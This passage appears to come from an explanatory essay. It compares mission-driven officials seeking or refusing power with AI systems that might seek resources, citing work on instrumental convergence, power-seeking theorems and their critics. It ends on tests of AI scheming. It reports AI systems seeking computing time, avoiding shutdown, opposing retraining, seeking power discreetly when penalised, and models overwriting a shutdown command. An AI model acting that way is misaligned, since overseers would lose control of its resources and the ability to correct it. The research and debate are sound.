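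EconPol's *What Are the Priorities of Bureaucrats?* used this method with more than 900 procurement officials in Finland and Germany. The officials had considerable discretion but little to gain in pay or promotion, and their decisions seemed to depend largely on intrinsic motivation, or interest in the work itself. The choices were about purchasing, so the study does not show whether the officials wanted larger budgets. They valued some competition among suppliers and regarded overly rigid regulation as the greatest threat to good procurement. Officials who object to rigid rules may want more discretion without wanting more money, and a survey limited to spending would not reveal their dissatisfaction.

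## What committed officials did: growth, restraint and resistance

Surveys and experiments mostly record what people say they would do, or what they do when little is at stake, while agency histories cover real laws, budgets and decades-long careers. In two of the best-known American cases of growth driven by officials' belief in their mission, a forester and a chemist at the Department of Agriculture won new powers in 1905 and 1906 against the wishes of Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House of Representatives.

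### Pinchot's forests and Wiley's food law

Gifford Pinchot became head of the department's forestry division in 1898. The Forest History Society (2016) credits him with designing the structure of the later Forest Service. The Interior Department controlled the national forest reserves, and Pinchot wanted them moved to his own department so that he could regulate their use more strictly. In 1903 Cannon denounced the plan on the House floor and called Pinchot's bureau a "cheat and a fraud", but Congress approved the transfer two years later.

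Carpenter (2001), in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, attributes this reversal to Pinchot's reputation and his allies. Pinchot publicised his bureau's work until much of the press accepted that it knew more about forests than anyone else. He also brought together groups that had little else in common, including women's clubs, the Sierra Club, western ranchers and the National Board of Trade. Several important members of the House Public Lands Committee who had voted with Cannon in 1903 supported Pinchot in 1905.

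Pinchot then used his new powers more broadly than Congress had expected. He charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that lawmakers had not foreseen when they passed the 1905 law. One senator wondered where he had got the right to legislate, and another politician complained about a publicity operation that mailed more than nine million circulars a year.

Harvey Wiley, head of the Bureau of Chemistry, campaigned for 20 years for a national law against impure food and drugs. Congress voted his bill down in the late 1890s and again in the early 1900s. Wiley and his staff lectured around the country, sent Congress data from his studies and won the support of more than 100 organisations, from the American Medical Association to the Women's Christian Temperance Union. They also wrote the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, which broke sharply with nineteenth-century practice. The Food and Drug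 Administration (FDA) now exercises the powers this law created.

In Carpenter's terms, both bureaus had gained autonomy, which means politicians deferred to them even when they wanted something else. He thinks an agency earns autonomy by offering something no other body can provide and by drawing support from many different groups, so that it doesn't depend on one party or interest.

In Niskanen's model, an agency gets a larger budget by exploiting what its sponsor doesn't know or can't refuse. Pinchot and Wiley instead changed what their sponsor was willing to support. In the earlier example with a unit cost of 60, a campaign that convinced the sponsor that every unit was worth 20 more would raise the largest acceptable programme from 80 units to 120, and its budget from 4,800 to 7,200. The efficient number would rise from 40 units to 60 only if the work really was worth that much more.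 If officials exaggerated its value, the public could pay for as many as 80 units more than the efficient number.

A budget-maximizer would gain as much from such a campaign as a zealot, so campaigning alone is not a sign of belief. The personal gains the two men could have made are more informative.

Pinchot could have made his name without a government job. According to American Heritage, George Vanderbilt hired him in 1892 to manage the forest on his North Carolina estate, and Pinchot opened a Manhattan office as a consulting forester the following year. Government work did bring him national fame and influence, and he later became governor of Pennsylvania. But when President Taft dismissed him in 1910, he and his associates worked to secure a successor who shared his view of the Forest Service's mission. He could no longer gain rank or salary in the agency, so this effort looks like commitment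 to the work, although he also wanted a successor he could influence.

Wiley's campaign had made him famous by 1905. In 1912 he left the government to run a laboratory for *Good Housekeeping* magazine. His fame helped his career, but a man who wanted only promotion would probably have looked for a quicker route than a 20-year campaign for a bill that Congress kept rejecting.

The foresters' belief in expert management was a moral principle, but it also suited their interests because it was a reason to employ more foresters. *Centennial Mini-Histories of the Forest Service* describes how the first professional foresters had to justify their presence, and did so by arguing that forestry was a science that nobody could learn just by being out in the woods. They believed that experts free from special-interest politics should manage public forests for "the greatest good of the greatest number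 in the long run".

Carpenter compares these successes with the failure of the Interior Department, which seemed to have better prospects. It controlled vast public lands and, under an 1879 law, distributed billions of dollars in pensions to Civil War veterans in every state. In 1902 Congress gave it more than $100 million to develop dry land in the West, with wide discretion over how to spend it. Within about ten years its Reclamation Service had squandered the money, and Congress imposed outside review on all its projects.

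Interior's officials presumably wanted rank and large budgets as much as Agriculture's did, so self-interest alone cannot explain the difference between the departments. Carpenter attributes it partly to a new generation of officials with unusual talents and a distinct view of what their bureaus were for. Mission zeal may therefore have contributed, but the successful bureaus also had better staff and stronger outside support. His comparison better explains why some agencies got the powers they wanted than why they wanted them.

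### One drug law, two explanations

Harry Anslinger, the first head of the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, is a harder case. He did not come to the job as an anti-drug campaigner. The Nation's *Federal Narcotics Czar* traces his appointment to a scandal in the Prohibition Bureau, where narcotics officials had padded their arrest record and a grand jury found strong signs that some were colluding with illegal sellers. Congress moved narcotics enforcement to a new bureau in the Treasury, and in August 1930 President Hoover chose Anslinger to lead it. Anslinger had been an assistant commissioner in the old bureau but had no connection with its narcotics work or the scandal.

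In 1937 Congress passed the Marihuana Tax Act, which used a federal tax to restrict cannabis. In *Outsiders* (1963), the sociologist Howard Becker treated the act as the result of a moral campaign. He called people who lead such campaigns moral entrepreneurs. They publicise something they think is wrong, win over organisations and build public support until the authorities make a rule against it.

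In *Bureaucracy and morality*, Dickson (1968) argued that the Bureau of Narcotics was protecting itself. Its budget had been shrinking steadily, so it "tried to appear more necessary" and to widen its operations. Dickson reasoned that a moralist would have convinced the public that marijuana was evil before seeking a law, whereas a bureaucrat would have obtained the law first and then built support for the new powers. Most of the publicity the bureau inspired came after the Act, which Dickson took as evidence for the bureaucratic explanation.

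The timing of a publicity campaign is weak evidence of an official's motive. Wiley had to campaign for years before his law passed because Congress kept rejecting it. An official who could get a bill passed without a public campaign would have little reason to run one first, however strongly he believed in it. Publicity after the Act could also have helped to enforce it. Pinchot, too, kept sending out circulars after he had gained control of the forests.

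The shrinking budget gave Anslinger a selfish reason to want new work, but it would also have worried an official who believed in the bureau's mission, since less money meant fewer agents to pursue drug sellers. The budget is therefore not evidence for one explanation over the other either.

The bureau's earlier behaviour is a problem for both Becker and Dickson. According to *The Marijuana Conviction* (Bonnie and Whitebread, 1974), the bureau did not seek a federal law in 1930 and 1931 because it feared that the law might be unconstitutional and the pharmaceutical industry would oppose it. It concentrated instead on persuading state legislatures to adopt a uniform drug law with a provision on cannabis. Anslinger did not rule out a federal law "at the appropriate time".

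This caution fits poorly with the picture of a moral crusade. But the bureau also sought state laws, which would give much of the work to state police, and this suggests that it wanted more than a larger role for itself. Its choice was a little like that of the food-safety chief who could have 100 state inspectors but none of her own. The evidence is not conclusive, because the bureau thought it could not get a federal law at the time and may have seen state laws as a first step towards one. Still, the bureau's interest in restricting cannabis went back almost to its creation, so money trouble explains the timing of the federal law better than it explains the original wish to restrict the drug.

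Chestnut Health Systems' *The Bureau of Narcotics* portrays Anslinger as sincerely believing that the country could end its drug problem by cutting off the supply while isolating and curing existing addicts. When he retired in 1962, he thought illicit drug use was close to extinction. An official concerned only with his budget would have had more reason to see a growing threat. However, Anslinger's belief in drug control does not show that it was his only reason for seeking the 1937 law. Most plausibly, he believed in the policy, and the bureau's needs affected when and how he pursued it.

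### Turning down power

Officials sometimes refuse to expand their agencies. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that many agency heads value autonomy more than size. A new task may bring rivals and public controversy, or leave staff unsure of their agency's purpose, and the extra money may not make up for these problems. One of Wilson's examples was J. Edgar Hoover, who kept the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) out of narcotics enforcement for years. The scandal that preceded Anslinger's appointment suggests why a director who cared about his agency's reputation might have been wary of drug cases.

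Postal officials refused when President Theodore Roosevelt and congressional Republicans tried, after 1905, to use the Post Office's moral policing powers against their political opponents. Those powers had grown under Anthony Comstock, a campaigner against obscenity who repeatedly persuaded Congress to extend his authority. Under him, the Post Office became what Carpenter calls the most feared moral police agency the country had known.

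The refusal makes more sense if the officials cared about their moral campaign and did not want anyone to use it for party politics. Officials who wanted power for its own sake might have welcomed the chance to do the president a favour. But the refusal could also have been self-protection, because the department's influence depended on its reputation as a guardian of public morals and on supporters who might have deserted it.

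The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways, asked to give up one of its duties. A 1920 law required it to draw up a national plan for merging railway companies. The commission started work that May but did not adopt a plan until 1929. In each year from 1926 to 1928, it asked Congress to remove the duty.

An earlier assignment had shown that growth could be unwelcome. In 1913 Congress told the commission to value the railways' assets and liabilities, and the law doubled the commission's size. Progressive politicians expected the work to take ten years, but even crude estimates of the assets took 20. Carpenter thinks the extra staff only exposed the commission's poor organisation and lack of analytical talent.

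Niskanen's original model cannot easily explain why an agency would ask for a smaller mandate. Downs's conservers might ask for one because they want a secure and easy job, but conscientious officials might also ask for one because they have concluded that they can't do the work well. Restraint is therefore no better than growth as evidence of whether an official is selfish.

### Four agencies under Reagan

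President Reagan's election in 1980 gave many career officials a leader who wanted their agencies to do less. He cut budgets, reversed policies and openly attacked the bureaucracy. For *What Motivates Bureaucrats?*, Golden (2000) interviewed senior career staff at four of the affected agencies to find out how they reacted. Golden chose Reagan's presidency because theories of bureaucracy predicted strong resistance to it.

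His administration also had unusually strong means of control. It appointed loyal conservatives at the top of agencies and at many levels below. The Office of Management and Budget told some agencies exactly how much to cut, and a unit within it reviewed their proposed regulations. Appointees could transfer or demote officials they distrusted.

Golden sorted the officials' responses into four categories adapted from the economist Albert Hirschman. Exit meant leaving the agency. Voice covered all resistance from inside it, including arguing with a superior, leaking and sabotage. Loyalty meant cooperating out of duty or agreement, and neglect meant cooperating out of fear or indifference. The table shows the main pattern in each agency.

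| Agency | What career officials mostly did | What helped to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Complied, with few objections or departures | Past defeats in Congress and the courts, and divisions between professions |
| Food and Nutrition Service | Complied, while appointees and consultants took over much of the policy work | Frequent policy changes in the past, and fear after the demotion of two senior officials |
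| Civil Rights Division | Argued, then complied, and often left or considered leaving | A record of court victories, strong team spirit, legal training and good outside job prospects |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Complied, except for a small group who leaked information and blew the whistle | A sense of duty and fear for their careers among the majority, and strong environmental beliefs among the whistle-blowers |

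Officials complied out of both duty and self-interest. At the highway safety agency, one official told Golden that career staff were there to do what they were told, because elected officials should decide policy. Another said, "You kept your mouth shut and your head low to keep your job." Officials in all four agencies described their role as giving appointees information and advice, then carrying out the decision even if they disagreed with it.

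Self-interest did not make these officials fight for larger budgets. The appointees, many of whom wanted cuts, controlled promotions, demotions and transfers. Ambitious officials therefore supported the cuts, and cautious ones avoided drawing attention to themselves with large requests. Golden rarely found anyone trying to increase an agency's budget. How much careerists want growth may depend heavily on whom they have to please.

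Careers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) give some support to Downs's view that zealots rarely reach the top. When the agency opened in 1970, it attracted both committed environmentalists and ambitious officials from elsewhere in government. Many of the environmentalists later left because they found the agency too slow and not zealous enough. Those who stayed seldom won promotion, while many of the ambitious recruits held important posts by 1980.

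The whistle-blowers were mostly environmentalists who remained in lower posts. They objected to the administration's policies, but Golden thought that frustration over their stalled careers had also weakened their loyalty to the agency. So even some of the clearest zealots in the study may have had personal reasons to resist. Colleagues tended to see the whistle-blowers as mavericks who damaged the agency's image and made appointees distrust everyone else.

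The lawyers in the Civil Rights Division resisted more openly. They challenged appointees before a decision and often left afterwards, though those who stayed usually argued the administration's case in court as strongly as they could. Of the 17 officials Golden interviewed there, 12 called themselves liberal. But political conviction was not enough to produce resistance, since staff at the Food and Nutrition Service also described themselves as liberal "do gooders" and almost all of them complied.

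The lawyers had advantages that the nutrition officials lacked. They were trained to argue, had a record of success to defend and had their colleagues' support. They could also find other jobs more easily, so leaving was less of a sacrifice. The number of people who quit is therefore a poor measure of how strongly an agency's staff believe in its work.

Golden's findings weaken the idea that career officials will usually sabotage leaders who threaten their agency. They are less useful for judging what those officials privately wanted, since someone who complied out of fear might prefer to tell an interviewer about democratic duty. Some officials also had little chance to resist, because appointees excluded them from meetings or took their cases away. Interviews could easily miss a small loss of effort, like the one that Spenkuch, Teso and Xu later found among procurement officers serving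 under presidents of the other party.

The study covered only senior officials and what they reported about their juniors, so resistance may have been more common in the lower ranks.

### Public service motivation and resistance

Golden studied actual behaviour but did not measure public service motivation (PSM). *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage* (Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2021) measured PSM but not actual behaviour, using a 2017 survey of federal officials in Brazil. The president at the time, Michel Temer, had taken office after the impeachment of the elected president. He had recently appeared to discuss bribery on tape, and his approval rating was 3% in some polls. Schuster and colleagues chose this setting because officials who resisted such a leader could plausibly claim to be defending the public interest.

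They asked officials to imagine managers insisting on a policy that the officials were convinced would seriously harm society. Respondents then rated how often they would object, resign or secretly resist, from "never" to "always or almost always". The questions about secret resistance drew on a list of tactics compiled by the public administration scholar Rosemary O'Leary, who calls such behaviour "guerrilla government".

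| Response to a harmful policy | Share who would do it at least "often" |
|---|---|
| Try to convince managers to stop it | 64.3% |
| Privately try to convince colleagues not to carry it out | 38.3% |
| Quit rather than carry it out | 33.7% |
| Privately inform outside groups or the media | 30.4% |
| Privately disobey and not carry it out | 25.1% |
| Privately undermine it inside the agency | 24.4% |

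Only 12.3% of officials would often use all four secret methods of resistance, while 7.5% would rarely or never resist in any way. Schuster and colleagues measured public service motivation (PSM) with 16 statements developed by Kim and colleagues. They measured willingness to object, quit and resist secretly on scales from 0 to 4. After adjusting for differences such as gender, education, income, experience, rank and institution, they found that officials who scored one point higher on PSM scored about 0.7 points higher on willingness to object, 0.5 on willingness to quit and 0.2 on willingness to resist secretly.

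Public service motivation (PSM) was most weakly linked to secret resistance. Of its components, attraction to public service was most clearly linked to this kind of resistance, while willingness to sacrifice oneself was more clearly linked to objecting and quitting. Personal risk also mattered. Among officials with similar levels of PSM, those who were closely supervised or thought they could easily lose their jobs were less willing to resist secretly.

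These answers probably exaggerate what officials would do, because promising to quit over an imaginary policy has no consequences. The scale was also poorly suited to quitting, since a person can usually quit a job only once. Only 15% of the officials invited took part, and about 1,700 answered all the questions on PSM and secret resistance. Schuster and colleagues found no sign that early respondents had higher PSM than late ones, but they could not check officials who never replied. A single survey also cannot show that PSM caused the willingness to resist.

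The survey question assumed that the policy was harmful, so the survey is hard to compare with Golden's study. Reagan had won an election, and many of his officials thought this gave him the right to make policy changes they disliked. A public-spirited official could reasonably obey such a president and resist one who seemed to lack any democratic mandate. High PSM therefore does not reliably predict obedience or resistance.

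Commitment can also determine who remains in an agency. In Brazil, 11% of the officials who said they would often quit also said they would often resist secretly, compared with 3% of the others. If the officials who said they would quit did leave, the agency would lose many of the people most willing to oppose a harmful policy.

Charles Cameron and John de Figueiredo use a mathematical model in *Quitting in Protest* (2020) and reach a different conclusion. In the model, officials who care about policy have less reason to work hard or stay when a president imposes policies on their agency. Moderates are the most likely to quit, while officials with more extreme views may stay in the hope of shaping policy under a later president. If presidents of opposing parties keep imposing their own policies, the agency can end up with only extremists and people who don't care about policy.

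The survey suggests that likely resisters would leave, whereas the model predicts that some of the most determined would stay. The two results may be compatible, because the survey measured general public spirit and the model concerns how strongly officials disagree about policy. A president who drives out public-spirited moderates might face less resistance at first but leave a more divided agency to the next president. This remains a prediction, because neither study followed officials through several changes of government.

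### What a history can show about motive

Historical evidence is most useful when an official's personal interest and the agency's mission favor different actions. Pinchot's effort to choose his successor is one example, because he had already lost his job. The Bureau of Narcotics is a weaker example, because it promoted state laws when it could not safely seek a federal one. When growth served both the mission and the official, as it did for Wiley, a historian can show that the official had both motives but has no good way to measure how much each contributed.

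Many of the records, including Pinchot's memoir, an important source for his view of the Forest Service, were written by people with a reason to present themselves well. Private letters and budget drafts can help correct for this, especially if officials wrote them before they knew how events would turn out. Carpenter used more than 50,000 pages of original documents, including agency memoranda and correspondence, partly because earlier historians had relied too heavily on laws and presidential records.

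Famous cases can also make zeal look more effective than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 bureau chiefs are zealots, and 5 of these zealots win large new powers, compared with 4 of the other 80 chiefs. A historian who studied only the nine successes would find a zealot behind more than half of them. Zealots would have succeeded more often than the others, but the historian would miss the 15 who failed and could not work out either group's success rate.

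Carpenter reduced this problem by including the Interior Department's failures, though he compared whole departments rather than zealous chiefs with other chiefs. Golden chose a period when resistance seemed especially likely, so finding so little of it is strong evidence against the idea that officials always fight for their agencies. But the strong controls that made Reagan's presidency threatening also made resistance difficult. Under a president with milder cuts and weaker controls, officials would have had less reason to resist but more opportunity.

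## Why an AI system with good aims might seek resources

Pinchot and Wiley needed more power to manage forests and police food as they thought right. An AI system with a worthwhile goal could have the same kind of reason to seek more computing time, money or authority, although it has no career to advance. Some researchers think that almost any capable system would have this reason, whatever its goal.

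### From a goal to a wish for resources

In a 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro considered a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot could use more computing power to run its algorithms and more money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Its harmless goal would therefore give it a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

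The robot in this story values money only as a way to play better chess, not out of greed. Omohundro (2016) wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that the same logic applies to anything trying to accomplish something, including committees and companies. It would therefore apply to a government agency too.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the idea instrumental convergence. It relies on a distinction between a final goal, which an agent wants for itself, and an instrumental goal, which it wants because it helps to reach another. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental ones, such as staying in operation, keeping their present goals and acquiring resources. The argument about resources has four premises:

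1. The system has a final goal and chooses its actions in order to reach it.
2. More resources would raise its chance of success, as they would for most other goals.
3. The system recognises this.
4. Nothing else in its goals, and no limit on what it can do, outweighs the benefit.

If all four are true, the system will try to get more resources. This applies to good goals too, because curing a disease takes resources such as laboratories, money and computing time, just as winning at chess takes resources.

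Even a system with a modest goal may seek more resources. Bostrom imagined one that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check would be less useful than the one before, but the system would continue if it had nothing better to do and could get the resources without giving anything up. Bostrom accepted that seeking more may not be worthwhile where resources are hard to get or other powerful agents already hold them.

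Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", but Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests an urge. People file their tax returns to stay out of trouble, and nobody would call that a drive. Likewise, an AI system might ask for more computing time because it would help with a task, without having an urge to get it.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

Omohundro and Bostrom made their argument informally. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a mathematical version of part of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

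Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or go through a door and choose one of three rooms to stay in forever. Its only goal is to maximize its long-run average reward. If the four possible endings have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order, shutdown has the highest reward in only 6 of the 24 possible orders. In the other 18, the best policy is to go through the door.

The general proof works in much the same way. If the possible futures after one action include a copy of those after another, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. Turner and colleagues measured an agent's power in a state by how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2, while one that can choose which of two states to stay in can expect 2/3.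 They concluded that, in environments with the right symmetries, most reward functions favour keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.

Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that agents that care almost as much about the distant future as about the present would accumulate resources. They also did not show when an agent's search for power would take power away from others. Their theorems apply to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, whereas real systems learn imperfect policies and usually see only part of their surroundings. The researchers expected the main conclusions to carry over, but left this to later work.

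Part of that work appeared in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli. It replaces the assumption of optimal behaviour with a weaker one, that changing a system's settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. In one example, a rule takes a number from 1 to 6 and returns outcome A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. The rule doesn't maximize anything, but five of its six settings lead to B. The theorem doesn't cover a rule that always returns A. An AI system that gave up computing time whenever its operators asked, regardless of its task, would resemble this second rule, so the theorem gives no reason to think such a system is impossible.

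In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects to drawing conclusions about real systems by counting reward functions. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent there can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland had nine states in the example above, there would be 12 possible endings, and the highest reward would be in Dreamland in 9 of every 12 arrangements. The same reasoning that implied the agent would avoid shutdown now implies that it will usually choose to count sheep for ever.

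Thorstad accepts the possible reply that a sensible agent would see all nine states as much the same, but points out that this abandons the counting argument, since the answer now depends on what the agent values rather than on how many states there are. He also doubts that we can learn much from rearranged rewards about what a trained system might have wanted. Upbringing and moral learning, not just luck, explain why a person would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her, and training could similarly shape an AI system's preferences. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but thought it might be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

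The theorems therefore show that a tendency to keep options open can arise without human instincts, but they don't establish how likely a system trained for medical research is to request more than its share of a computing budget.

### Where the argument can fail

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, raises the possibility that an AI system has no final goal. A lot of technology performs tasks without wanting anything, and intelligent technology might too. But people have a strong economic reason to build systems that act as though they had goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that a language model is not very goal-directed by itself, but developers can build it into a larger system that takes an objective from a user, makes a plan and carries it out. The argument that AI systems might seek resources applies better to such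 a system, at least while it is working on the task.

Gallow's main objection is that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. If a system's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the milk. A means that helps with one goal can get in the way of another.

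To test the thesis more generally, Gallow assumed that an ideally rational system had random desires and asked what it would choose. In a single decision between two actions, it was equally likely to prefer either one. When there were several options or stages, it was somewhat more likely to choose actions that left less to chance, to preserve its present desires in many decisions, and to choose actions that gave it more choices later. He found no general bias towards acquiring resources.

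The bias towards later choices gives the original argument some support. Suppose a system is offered a different prize on each of five days, knows in advance what the prizes are, and can take only one. If its desires are random, there is a one-in-five chance that it likes the first prize best, so it will probably wait. Money and computing time are useful in a similar way, because their owner can decide later what to do with them.

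Having more choices does not necessarily make a system safe or powerful. Gallow describes a game in which a system can take a safe exit or play Russian roulette, and faces the same decision again each time it survives. A system with random desires may be more likely to play than to leave, because playing leads to more decisions. Seeking resources can also reduce a system's options, for example by making people less willing to work with the system.

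Tarsney identified conditions in which the argument holds. Suppose a system can use its computing time on either of two projects. Whichever it chooses has a 40% chance of success with 100 hours and a 60% chance with 200. If the system can get the extra hours without giving anything up, taking them helps if its goals favor the success of either project and does no harm otherwise. Tarsney proved that a system with random goals is more likely to choose the larger set of options in cases like this. If the extra resources widen its options in every direction, it will almost certainly choose them, and will even take a small risk to get them.

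Tarsney added that such clear cases are rare. Most choices open some possibilities and close others, so it is often impossible to tell which option gives a system more power without knowing its goals. Suppose the extra 100 hours came only if the system gave up access to patient records. A system designing molecules might accept the trade, while one looking for side effects might refuse. Tarsney thought his results would predict behaviour better for systems with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and a system advising on a research budget is far from having such a chance.

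A system might also fail to recognise that resources would help it. Bostrom expected this to become less common as systems grew more intelligent. But training might lead a system to seek resources even without that insight. Thorstad describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent also learned to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks capable language models, which have learned from a vast range of text, are much less likely to make this mistake.

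Thorstad's main criticism is that other values can outweigh the benefit of resources. He has many uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He also distinguishes three claims that Bostrom's thesis can seem to combine: that resources might help an agent reach its goals, that the agent might pursue them, and that it might pursue them so far that it permanently disempowers humanity. Evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the third.

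The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a system that was told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gave everyone tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad put a similar case to the language model GPT-4o, which refused and replied that its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering. This reply shows that a model can recognise the competing values, but it is weaker evidence of how a model would act during a long task.

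Thorstad's criticism weakens the prediction of catastrophe much more than the prediction that AI systems will ask for resources. He admits that most people pursue money in ordinary ways, and that he hopes to receive his salary every month. A medical-research system could respect every law, care about patients and still argue sincerely that it should have more computing time. Its other values might give it no reason not to ask, even though they would stop it from stealing the time.

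### How an AI system differs from a committed official

A committed official and an AI system can both seek resources without being selfish. The food-safety chief who wants 100 more inspectors because inspections save lives is reasoning as Omohundro and Bostrom describe. Thorstad argues that seeking power, in the sense used in Turner and colleagues' theorems, is compatible with a selfless wish to benefit humanity, because it only means trying to be in a better position to achieve one's goals.

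An official who seeks a larger budget to serve the agency's mission usually has other reasons too. Bostrom observed that people accumulate resources for comfort, status, friends and influence, and perhaps less often for altruistic aims. An AI system has no salary, pension or next job, so these can't be why it asks for a larger budget.

An AI system also lacks some of the things that hold officials back. Managing more people is tiring, and officials who fear for their careers may keep quiet, as many did under Reagan. An AI system doesn't tire of supervising a larger project or worry about promotion. Removing self-interest therefore removes some reasons for restraint as well as some reasons to seek growth.

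| Influence | Committed official | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the work | Often a reason to seek growth | A goal could have the same effect |
| Pay and career | A reason for growth or for caution, depending on who controls promotion | None |
| Fatigue | Makes a larger agency less attractive | None |
| Colleagues | Can encourage or discourage requests | Only as far as training or instructions make their views matter |
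| Deference to those in charge | Comes from duty, law or fear | Comes mainly from training and instructions |

An AI system may also care less than an official about keeping its own position. Bostrom pointed out that software can make exact copies of itself, so the survival of any one copy may not matter much to its goals. It matters more that some later system has the same goals, much as Pinchot wanted a like-minded successor after Taft dismissed him. A medical-research system might accept being replaced by a better model with the same aim, but argue against being retrained for other work.

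Developers can also try to train an AI system to defer to others on decisions about its own resources, as many of Golden's officials did on policy, by giving honest advice and then accepting the outcome. If the training works, the system might explain why more computing time would help and then work with whatever it got. Deference would then be one of the values that can outweigh the usefulness of resources.

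It is hard to know whether the training has worked. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that penalising a system whenever people see it seeking power could teach it to seek power discreetly, or when nobody is watching closely. This could happen because seeking power often leads to results that training rewards. Similarly, an official who complies out of duty looks the same as one who complies out of fear while the boss is watching. Developers, unlike legislatures, can retrain the system to try to change its goals directly. But Tarsney notes that it is at least hard to be very confident before deployment that training has removed an unwanted tendency.

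Because of these differences, separating pay from the size of the budget would not restrain an AI system. A fixed ceiling would still limit what it could use, and independent information about costs would still expose an exaggerated request, because neither control depends on the system's motive.

### Dividing a computing budget

Suppose a research institute has 100 units of computing time for the year. It asks a medical-research AI system how to divide them between the system's own search for new drugs and human researchers' trial of an existing drug. The researchers need computing time to analyse patients' scans. The figures in this example are invented.

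If the search gets x units, it will produce 10√x healthy years of life for patients. If the trial gets y units, it will produce 20√y. The square roots mean that each extra unit adds less than the one before. To get the most from the budget, the institute should keep moving units from one project to the other until the last unit adds the same amount in both. This happens when

x / y = (10 / 20)² = 1/4,

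so the search should get 20 units and the trial 80. Together they would produce about 224 healthy years.

| How the AI system values the two projects | Units for its search | Units for the trial | Healthy years produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only its own search | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Weighs both fairly and accurately | 20 | 80 | 224 |
| Weighs both fairly but overrates its search by half | 36 | 64 | 220 |
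| Weighs both fairly but thinks its search is three times as useful as it is | 69 | 31 | 194 |

A system that counts only the benefit from its own search asks for all the computing time and loses more than half of the possible benefit. It resembles an official with a narrow loyalty, because it aims to find new drugs for patients but gives no weight to the patients the trial would help. More computing time always helps its search, so the argument from instrumental convergence applies to it directly.

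The system that weighs both projects fairly also aims for computing time to produce as much health as possible, but it doesn't need to use that time itself. The 80 units the human researchers have also serve its goal. Taking a unit from them would set that goal back, so the system has an instrumental reason not to take it. A broad goal can therefore limit a system's requests without any special rule against seeking resources.

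This restraint depends on the system judging its own usefulness correctly. If it overrates its search by 50%, it values the search at 15√x and asks for 36 units instead of 20. It could still sincerely say that it had considered the patients in both projects equally. The food-safety chief could make the same mistake about her own inspectors.

If the system in this example overrates the search by half, patients lose only about four healthy years, or less than 2% of the total, because the units it moves would have added roughly the same amount in either project. The loss can be larger if the institute can't divide the budget. If all 100 units had to go to one project, the search would produce 100 healthy years and the trial 200. The system would still recommend the trial if it overrated the search by half, but if it overrated the search by more than a factor of two, it would recommend the search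 and patients would lose 100 healthy years.

Even a fair and accurate system might want more authority over the budget. Suppose early results will show whether the search is worth 5√x or 15√x, with equal probability. Keeping the split at 20 and 80 would still produce about 224 healthy years on average. Changing it after the results would produce about 228. The system could therefore ask for control of all 100 units while honestly intending to give most of them to the trial. This is close to Tarsney's case of a larger set of options, since the system could still choose the original split.

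The extra four years come from changing the split in response to the results, which the institute's own staff could do if they saw the same results in time. If the institute gave the system control and the system overrated its search by half, the average would fall to about 225, and the institute would have given up its authority and lost most of the gain.

The institute can't tell from the size of the request which kind of system it has. If the search were worth 15√x, 36 units would be the right amount, and an accurate system would request as much as the overconfident one does now. Comparing the system's past forecasts with what its searches found would help to tell them apart. An overconfident system that cared about all the patients should lower its request when it saw a poor record, while one that cared only about its own search would still want all 100 units.

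## What tests of AI systems show about resource-seeking and self-advocacy

The research institute in the last example worries that its AI system might argue for more computing time than its work deserves, or take computing time that nobody had given it. Researchers have mostly tested for the second kind of behaviour, in which a system takes resources or avoids shutdown against instructions. They have done much less work on self-advocacy, in which a system argues that it should have more resources or authority, or stay in operation.

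### Why early tests were hard to interpret

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Trainers believed that a chimpanzee called Nim was forming sentences, but the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed the videos and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

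Summerfield and colleagues thought AI researchers risked a similar mistake. Much of the researchers' evidence was anecdotal, and many studies lacked proper control conditions or a clear theory of what would count as scheming. Researchers tended to describe the results as if models had beliefs and intentions. In one experiment, researchers asked models to solve a series of maths problems and then, midway, to shut themselves down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command. The two instructions conflicted, so the models had to neglect one of them, and overwriting the command need not indicate self-preservation.

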